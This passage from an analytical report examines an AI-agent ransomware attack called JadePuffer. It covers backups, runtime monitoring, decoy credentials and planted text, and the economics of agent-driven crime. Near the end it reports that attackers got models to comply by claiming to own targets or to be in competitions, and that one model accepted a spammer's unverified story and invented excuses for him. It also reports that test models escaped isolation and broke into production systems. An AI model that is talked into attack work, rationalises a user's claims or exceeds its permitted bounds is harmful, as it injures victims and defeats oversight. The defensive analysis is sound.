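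Removing the socket closes one way out of a container, but an attacker might find another, such as a flaw in the operating system, or might not need to get out. If the owner has connected a shared folder of models to the container and allowed Langflow to change it, ransomware can encrypt those models from inside the container. Langflow usually only needs to read these files, so the owner can make the folder read-only.

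### Backups of databases and models

CISA advises businesses to keep three copies of important files on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. It also recommends keeping offline copies, which an intruder can't reach over the network, and regularly testing that the company can restore its data. A second database server that continuously copies the first does not count as a backup, because it copies deletions too.

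Attackers often try to destroy backups before they attack the original data. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* describes several ways to prevent this. The backup service can block anyone from changing or deleting a copy until a set date. It can keep deleted copies for a time in an area that customer accounts can't alter, or carry out a deletion only after a delay and an alert. It can also require approval for deletions through a separate channel, so that a stolen administrator's password is not enough to delete backups.

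The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead of keeping a fixed number. If a service stores only the last ten, an attacker can replace every good copy by quickly saving ten corrupted ones. An attacker can also make encrypted backups unreadable by deleting the encryption key, so the NCSC suggests printing the master key and keeping it in a safe.

If JadePuffer's victim had kept such a backup under a separate login, the root password would not have been enough to destroy it. The company would still have lost any changes made since the last copy, unless it could recover them from its logs, and its services would have been down until it finished restoring. Datapath, which sells IT services, warns that even an unalterable backup can take too long to restore if a company has not tested how quickly it can do so.

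Clark recommends keeping offline or unalterable copies of the AI model versions in use. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Restoring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes at full speed, while Clark says retraining would take weeks or months. A company can make a new copy whenever it finishes training a version.

The training data and code need copies too. Clark writes that companies commonly keep the data on the same machine as the model. All these copies should be stored where that machine can't change them.

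### Watching how programs behave

In runtime monitoring, a sensor on the server records events such as starting another program, opening a file or making a connection, and compares them with rules. Clark's recommendation of it is advice from a seller, but the behaviours on Clark's list do match the July attack closely:

- A web application such as Langflow starts other programs that it has no reason to run.
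- An application contacts the Docker socket, especially to create or start a container.
- Somebody creates a container with full privileges that can also see the host's processes or its entire disk.
- A program in a container uses a standard Linux tool to run commands on the host.
- Many files ending in ".locked" appear in folders that hold AI models.

Any of the first four could have given a warning before ENCFORGE ran. The fifth comes too late for files that have already changed, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different file extension.

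JadePuffer probably would have triggered a rule that watches for new programs under a web application's account, because some of its payloads started other programs. Clark's claim that such a rule "will catch this regardless of the payload being run" is too strong, because Python code running inside Langflow can read environment variables or log in to a database without starting another program. The agent's fifth escape script connected to Docker directly from Python. A rule that looked only for the separate program used earlier would have missed this, but a rule that watched the Docker socket would have caught it.

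False alarms are another difficulty, because Langflow is partly meant to run its users' code, and some of that code may start other programs for good reasons. An owner has to learn what is normal on a particular server before alerts are useful. Creating a privileged container is a better signal, because Langflow never needs to do it.

The owner of the production database needed a different kind of monitoring, because MySQL can delete a database without starting a new program. An audit tool that records MySQL logins and commands could have raised an alarm when root logged in from an unfamiliar address or deleted the table of Nacos settings. A runtime sensor might have detected MySQL trying to read the Docker socket when the attacker was looking for a way out of the container.

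A block list might have interrupted the July visit, because Sysdig had published the attacker's network address on 1 July and the attacker used it again two days later. Few defenders can rely on this, since attackers can easily switch to a new address.

### Do the attacker's comments help?

Clark argues that "intent is now legible" because code written by a language model includes explanations of its purpose, which give defenders a new way to detect attacks and decide which are urgent. The argument is more convincing for judging urgency than for detection. An analyst who reads a comment about databases to delete can see at once that the intruder wants to destroy data. Working that out from the commands alone might take longer, particularly with hundreds of payloads to read.

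The comments can also mislead the analyst. According to one of JadePuffer's comments, the attacker had already backed up the data, but Clark found no evidence of this. A company that trusted the comment might have prepared for a leak and paid to get back a copy that may not have existed.

Comments have more serious problems as a means of detection. The payloads arrived in Base64, so a security tool would have to save and decode each request before it could search the text. Many legitimate programmers now use AI too, so heavily commented code is not suspicious in itself. An attacker can also easily tell the model not to write comments, or remove them with a common tool, without affecting how the code works.

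Defenders should read any code comments they capture but not depend on them, because an attacker can remove them. A detection rule based on what the code does, such as creating a privileged container, still works without the comments.

### Decoy credentials and planted text

A decoy credential is a password or key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is almost certainly hostile. The owner leaves it where an intruder will look and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. JadePuffer searched environment variables and opened files whose names suggested they held credentials, so it would very likely have collected one.

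A decoy credential triggers an alarm only when an intruder uses it. In July the agent tried to log in to internal databases and caches with the credentials it had found, so a decoy database credential would probably have exposed it. In June, no known login clearly depended on anything the agent had stolen from the Langflow server, so a decoy there might not have triggered an alarm while the agent destroyed the database. A decoy could not have caught the first login either, because the attacker already had the real password.

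Planted text works as an alarm if it leads an AI agent to do something an ordinary program would not, such as visiting an address that the text only describes. Sysdig caught an agent this way in May, and Palisade Research's decoy server identified eight possible agents. According to social media posts that Intruder collects, the security company VulnCheck's decoy Langflow server also detected an address that Microsoft had linked to an AI agent campaign.

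These results come from honeypots, which have no legitimate users, so they don't show how many agents a trap would catch on a working company server. A company's own AI agents might read the planted text and set off false alarms. Capable models may also recognise a trap, as Pasquini and colleagues warn. Decoy credentials depend less on fooling a model, because an intruder usually has to try a password to find out whether it works.

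### What has to happen automatically

The published timings from the two attacks show how little time defenders would have had to respond to an alert. Suppose monitoring raised an alarm at the first event in each sequence below, and a security team read it 30 minutes later.

| Sequence | Alarm | Attacker's last recorded step | Team reads the alert | Delay after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
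| June: new Nacos administrator | 19:34:24, account added | 19:35:18, login succeeds | 20:04:24 | 29 min 6 s |
| July: escape from the container | 12:07:01, first script | 12:12:28, script with the encryption run | 12:37:01 | 24 min 33 s |

The agent took 31 seconds to go from the failed Nacos login to the corrected payload, so it could have made 58 such repairs before anybody looked. A team that read its alerts after five minutes would still have missed the Nacos login. In July, that team would have opened the alert 27 seconds before the final script, leaving too little time to investigate.

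The best automatic response in July would have been to refuse the request for a privileged container, because there would then have been nothing to undo. The next best would have been to stop Langflow's container as soon as the request appeared, which would have ended the final script running inside it. The script waited at least five seconds after copying ENCFORGE and five more after the trial run, so about ten seconds passed between its first new container and the start of encryption. Stopping Langflow's container a few seconds too late would have achieved much less, because ENCFORGE was designed to keep running outside it.

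Owners need to respond just as quickly to stolen keys. A November 2026 post on Intruder's page summarises a Microsoft finding that an AI agent went from searching GitHub to copying secrets out of a company's cloud key store in five minutes. An owner can set a cloud key to stop working when somebody uses it from an unfamiliar place.

People can still help stop longer attacks, such as the half-hour attack on the production database. If the first root login from an unknown address had triggered a phone call to an administrator, they might have had time to cut the connection before the deletions. If the alert had gone to a queue that somebody checks every half hour, they would probably have seen it too late. For backup systems, the NCSC recommends alerts that can reach people even when an attacker has compromised the company's own systems.

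Automatic responses work best when they are narrow and easy to reverse. Stopping a Langflow container by mistake interrupts some workflows until somebody restarts it. Shutting down a production database over a false alarm could halt the whole business, and an attacker who learned of the rule could trigger it on purpose. A company can safely automate blocking one connection or suspending one account, and let a person decide whether to take the database offline.

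## What does the case show about AI-driven cybercrime?

Clark ended the first JadePuffer report by claiming that carrying out a ransomware attack now takes little more skill than running an AI agent, that agents make old software flaws cheap to exploit on a large scale, and that attacks like this one will become more common. A single attack can't prove any of this, but security companies have since published enough about other criminals to test the claims.

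### Has ransomware become easier to run?

Clark writes that "tradecraft that once implied a capable human now implies a capable model." This fits the technical part of the JadePuffer attack, in which the agent worked its way through unfamiliar programs and repaired its own code. But nobody knows how skilled the operator was, so the case doesn't show how little skill a person needs to run such an attack.

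Criminals' conversations with their models are better evidence. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), security researchers at Cisco Talos studied logs and instruction files that AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines. One attacker wanted a tool for DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. The attacker's questions showed little understanding of programming, but a model wrote the basic tool. When faults appeared, the attacker couldn't fix them without the model, which had begun to object to the work. The attacker apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic.

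A more experienced attacker, who kept notes in French, used AI to turn published attack code into a system for stealing passwords and keys from web servers. The system exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web programming framework. One of its folders held 3,048 source files. The system mislabelled flaws, and some of its features did not work. Talos judged the attacker to be an intermediate programmer at best, and better at running break-ins than at writing software.

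The researchers concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Unskilled people ended up with limited tools that they could not improve, while skilled ones built effective systems for breaking in or found new flaws to sell or report. The sample probably leans towards careless attackers, because careful ones delete their logs, so it can't show how common each kind of attacker is.

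Agents have made it easier to attempt an attack, but Clark's claim is about a full ransomware operation. Even without agents, running one took less skill than it might seem, because many gangs rent their ransomware to affiliates, criminals who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. Affiliates don't have to write an encryption program, but they can still get stuck inside an unfamiliar network, which is probably where an agent helps most. The operator still has to preserve the key and collect the ransom, and JadePuffer's operator apparently did neither in June.

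### Are old flaws cheaper to exploit?

Clark writes that agents make it "effectively free" to try every known flaw against every exposed machine. But Truesec notes that some ransomware groups that specialise in small victims were automating their attacks with scripts long before AI became widespread. Checking many machines for one flaw was already easy. The hard part was writing working attack code for each flaw and then dealing with whatever was on the machine.

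An agent could reduce that second cost. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a tool that Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026. The tool identifies the software and version running on a target and looks for published flaws in that version. A model then writes code to test a flaw. If the attack works, the model searches the captured files for passwords and chooses a command that might give the attacker more control. In one version of the tool, the model can only propose attacks, and a separate program checks whether they worked, so the model can't count a failed attack as a success.

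The tool's developer added and rewrote stages during a first session of about eight and a half hours. Every target was on a private network, and some were invented practice applications, so there is no evidence that the tool worked against a real company. Clark leaves open whether its purpose was criminal. Clark also cites earlier research in which a model exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given a description of each. Public security advisories provide such descriptions, so old flaws will probably become easier to exploit.

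A real criminal had less impressive results. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang who left a working server open to the internet. The security company CloudSEK found it. The affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for a flaw in Confluence, a program for company wikis, with no confirmed hits. The successful break-ins used leaked passwords and an unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program.

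The catalogue numbers of the Confluence and Metabase flaws both begin with 2026, so neither was old. The Langflow flaw is the only old software flaw that JadePuffer is known to have exploited successfully. Clark's claim about old flaws is plausible, but these cases support the narrower claim that attackers with agents can try a great many targets with little effort, and that most attempts still fail.

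### What an attacker can expect to earn

Attackers can afford many failures if each attempt is cheap enough. A simple formula shows how the cost matters:

expected profit per target = chance of payment × ransom − cost of the attempt

The chance of payment is the chance that every step succeeds, from the break-in to the victim's decision to pay. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the ransom is always $10,000.

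| Method | Chance of payment | Cost of the attempt | Expected profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person working by hand | 5% | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Fixed script | 0.2% | $1 | $19 |
| Agent on a paid model | 2% | $20 | $180 |
| Agent on stolen computing power | 2% | $1 | $199 |
| Agent on a paid model, after victims hear that payment is useless | 0.05% | $20 | −$15 |
| Agent on stolen computing power, after victims hear the same | 0.05% | $1 | $4 |

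The skilled person has the best chance of success but still loses money on this target. They would do better to attack a large company that could pay much more. An agent makes the small company worth attacking, as Clark's argument about cost implies.

The comparison with a script supports Truesec. A script already costs almost nothing to run, so an agent can earn more than one only by succeeding more often. With these numbers, an agent on a paid model would have to raise the chance of payment from 0.2% to just over 0.39%. An agent that can repair a failed login or read an unexpected file format might do that. Nobody has published success rates for criminals' agents and scripts against the same targets, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

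Stealing the computing power adds only $19 to the agent's profit while victims are still paying, but it matters much more once word spreads that the attacker can't restore the data and few victims pay. An agent using a paid model then loses money, while one using stolen computing power still makes $4 per target. If every victim knew that payment was useless, none would pay and both agents would lose money.

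An attacker can do a lot of damage for a small profit. At $4 per target, 10,000 attempts bring in five ransoms and a profit of $40,000. If the agent destroys data at one target in ten, 1,000 companies lose data, and five of them also pay a ransom without recovering it. Truesec calls the lost key "a critical mistake for a serious ransomware operator". That is true for a gang that depends on its reputation, but the mistake may not deter an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing.

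The formula leaves out money laundering, the risk of arrest and the cost of gaining access. JadePuffer started with a working root password. If an operator paid $300 for each password, an attempt with an agent on a paid model would cost $320 and need at least a 3.2% chance of payment to break even. If the database was badly protected, a working password would probably raise the chance well above 3.2%. At that price, running the agent could be a small part of the total cost.

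Sysdig has not published an estimate of what JadePuffer's agent cost to run. The university prototype's $0.70 per run is only a rough guide, because that program didn't have to break in.

### Running an agent on stolen computing power

Clark's first JadePuffer report puts the attacker's cost at "close to zero" if the agent runs on stolen credentials through LLMjacking. Sysdig's early figure of $46,000 a day for the victim's cost was a modelled worst case. By September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the possible cost to victims at more than $100,000 a day. Some attackers wanted free access for themselves, and others sold it to people who had been banned by a provider or lived in sanctioned countries. In 2025 the trade grew into a black market handling billions of stolen tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

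An attacker may not need a stolen key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, requires no login by default. If the owner of an Ollama server makes it reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can use its models. Clark cites researchers who counted about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries.

The attack tool that Sysdig observed in June 2026 used one of these servers. Its requests named three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't offer, so the developer probably built it for paid services and then switched to the free server. It also requested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Free computing power is therefore less valuable than the number of exposed servers suggests, because many of them may be unable to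 run a model good enough for a difficult attack.

There is no evidence that JadePuffer used stolen computing power. The agent did search the Langflow server for keys to AI services, which an attacker could have used to run later attacks at the victim's expense. The security company Sophos (2026) describes credentials for these services as an increasingly valuable target.

### Have such attacks multiplied?

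At least three other ransomware operations used AI agents in 2026, and people seem to have done more of the work in each than in JadePuffer's. The best documented is Aur0ra. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that Sophos recovered files from the gang's use of Cursor, an AI coding assistant. The attackers gave agents objectives and stolen logins. The agents then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further guidance. In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages every user's account. People carried out the initial break-in and deployed the ransomware at the end.

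One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try "less noisy" methods. OODAloop compares the agent to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". Reuters counted at least seven companies that the gang breached between 8 April and 21 May 2026. JadePuffer's attack came later but is still the first complete case, because the gang did not have their agents carry out the whole extortion.

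Baciu inferred from the timing that the September attack on a British school, by an affiliate of the 3AM gang, also mixed human and AI work. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one part after another 49 seconds, and switched to a different tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine retries the gap was between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change, while moving on to a new task took minutes. A person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries, although Bitdefender could not rule out somebody copying text between the model and the victim's machine. Anyone who saw only the nine retries could easily have concluded that an agent was working alone, and JadePuffer's few published timings could mislead in the same way.

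The Rhysida affiliate controlled the agent even more tightly. Agents lose track of earlier work when a session ends, so the affiliate saved notes for the agent to read in the next one. The notes listed the access already gained and the rules to follow, including a ban on testing stolen passwords without permission. According to IntelFusions, CloudSEK had earlier found an affiliate of another gang, Gentlemen, directing attacks through an AI assistant.

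Other criminals have automated parts of the business outside the ransomware attack. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated group whose agents collected thousands of logins in under six hours, according to Google. Criminals can sell such logins to ransomware gangs. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that around a dozen agents wrote and tested malware inside a customer's network in May, trying more than 70 ways to get past security software. The same operator later used the results in a ransomware attack. The operator may have been the Aur0ra gang, which Sophos also believes used AI to test its tools, so the two should not be counted as separate groups without more evidence.

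LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reported on 30 November that the number of ransomware brands with affiliates using AI was still growing. That supports a weak form of Clark's prediction. Sysdig says that in June it saw an agent do the technical work from the first server to the ransom note, but none of the later cases repeats this.

Published reports also make it hard to tell how fast the attacks are increasing. The first reports of the Aur0ra break-ins appeared in late August, more than three months after the last one Reuters counted, so a run of reports in the autumn can describe attacks from the spring. Researchers found both the Aur0ra and Rhysida operations because the criminals had left files open to the internet. More careful gangs could be carrying out similar attacks without being counted.

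Statistics about AI in cybercrime vary widely because they measure different things. Baciu distinguishes between attacks in which AI wrote the malware, those in which it helped human programmers, and those in which it chose the commands during the break-in. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", which covers all three and more. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October, uses a similarly broad term, "linked to". Its figure is close to the 80% in the working paper that MIT Sloan withdrew.

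A narrower count by Sophos gives a much smaller number. It covers a year of cases from the company's monitoring service, up to the end of June 2026. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but Sophos could confirm that attackers had used AI in only 34. It found four more through other investigations. The 34 are a minimum, because an attacker's use of AI often leaves no trace on the victim's machines. But counting every suspected case could overstate attackers' use of AI, since Sophos could not confirm the other 52. Neither count shows whether agents have increased the total number of ransomware attacks.

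### Attacks by criminals and accidents in tests

In 2026 AI models also broke into real systems without any criminal involved. OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that this happened while OpenAI was testing models with deliberately relaxed safeguards. The models escaped the isolated test environment, combined several real security flaws and broke into production systems to reach the goal of the test. Talos treats this as proof that agents can carry out serious attacks and that only "malicious intent" is missing.

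The test in which AI models went beyond the systems their developer had meant them to attack is strong evidence of what models can do. It doesn't count as an AI-driven crime, because nobody chose a victim or demanded money. It also had a different cause from JadePuffer, where the operator sent an agent to attack a company and the agent did roughly what the operator wanted. Better isolation of test environments would help prevent incidents like the one in the test, but it wouldn't prevent attacks like JadePuffer.

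The test is also weak evidence of what criminals can do today with the same models, because a laboratory can switch off safeguards that a paying customer has to get around. Criminals can download open-weight models with no safeguards, but these are usually less capable than the leading laboratories' best models. This difference in capability matters less for attacks like JadePuffer's, which relied on known flaws and a working password, than for attacks that require finding new flaws.

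### What model providers can detect and block

A company that runs a model for customers can read the requests it receives. An agent's requests usually include the operator's instructions and the results of each command, so the company can see much more of an attack than the victim can. Sysdig got a similar view of the tool it observed in June because the tool sent its full instructions with every request to the exposed server. A company running a model can refuse an attacker's requests, close the account and warn the victim.

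Attackers often get past the refusals with a simple story. Talos found no sophisticated tricks in the logs it studied. Attackers claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition, and the models usually complied. Others divided the work into harmless-looking pieces or replaced suspicious verbs with neutral ones. The Aur0ra gang described its break-ins as authorised security tests. The model that objected to the DDoS tool had already delivered the basic version.

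One case shows that a user's explanation can persuade a model without proof. A man running a bulk email operation asked the model whether his mailings were legal. It replied that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. When he said the recipients were former users of his own site, the model accepted this without checking and even invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted it.

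Refusing every such request would also stop legitimate work, because professional testers use the same methods to break into their clients' systems. A provider could ask customers to prove that they are authorised before a model attacks a live system. It could also judge whole sessions instead of single requests, because the purpose of code that tests a login may become clear only when the same session goes on to delete databases and write a ransom note. The damage may already be done by then, as JadePuffer's note came after the encryption, though before most of the known deletions.

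Talos's results may make safeguards look weaker than they are, because an attacker who gets past them leaves thousands of lines of logs to find, while one blocked on the first day leaves few. The logs are good evidence that safeguards fail often, but they can't show what share of attackers a provider stops.

Attackers can also spread their work across providers. Aur0ra's operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added models from xAI and Moonshot. Each provider would have seen only part of the operation. The gang reached the models through Cursor, which was in a better position to notice the pattern. One attacker in Talos's logs switched from a model that refused a task to one without restrictions, which completed it.

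LLMjacking creates a different problem because the requests come from a real customer's account, and closing that account cuts off the victim as well as the thief. A provider can still look for sudden changes in an account's location or spending, and a customer can set a spending limit, but neither works if the thief uses the stolen key sparingly.

No provider can monitor an open-weight model that attackers run themselves. According to The Hacker News, Google suspects one group linked to China of breaking into companies' cloud accounts and installing such a model there. The group appears to be spying, but criminals could use the same method. The owner of the cloud account might notice the extra computing cost. Clark points out that the owner of an exposed Ollama server would see only a busy machine and an open connection unless they recorded the requests. Requiring a login on these servers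 would deprive criminals of some free computing power, but they could still run the models on hardware they rented or bought.
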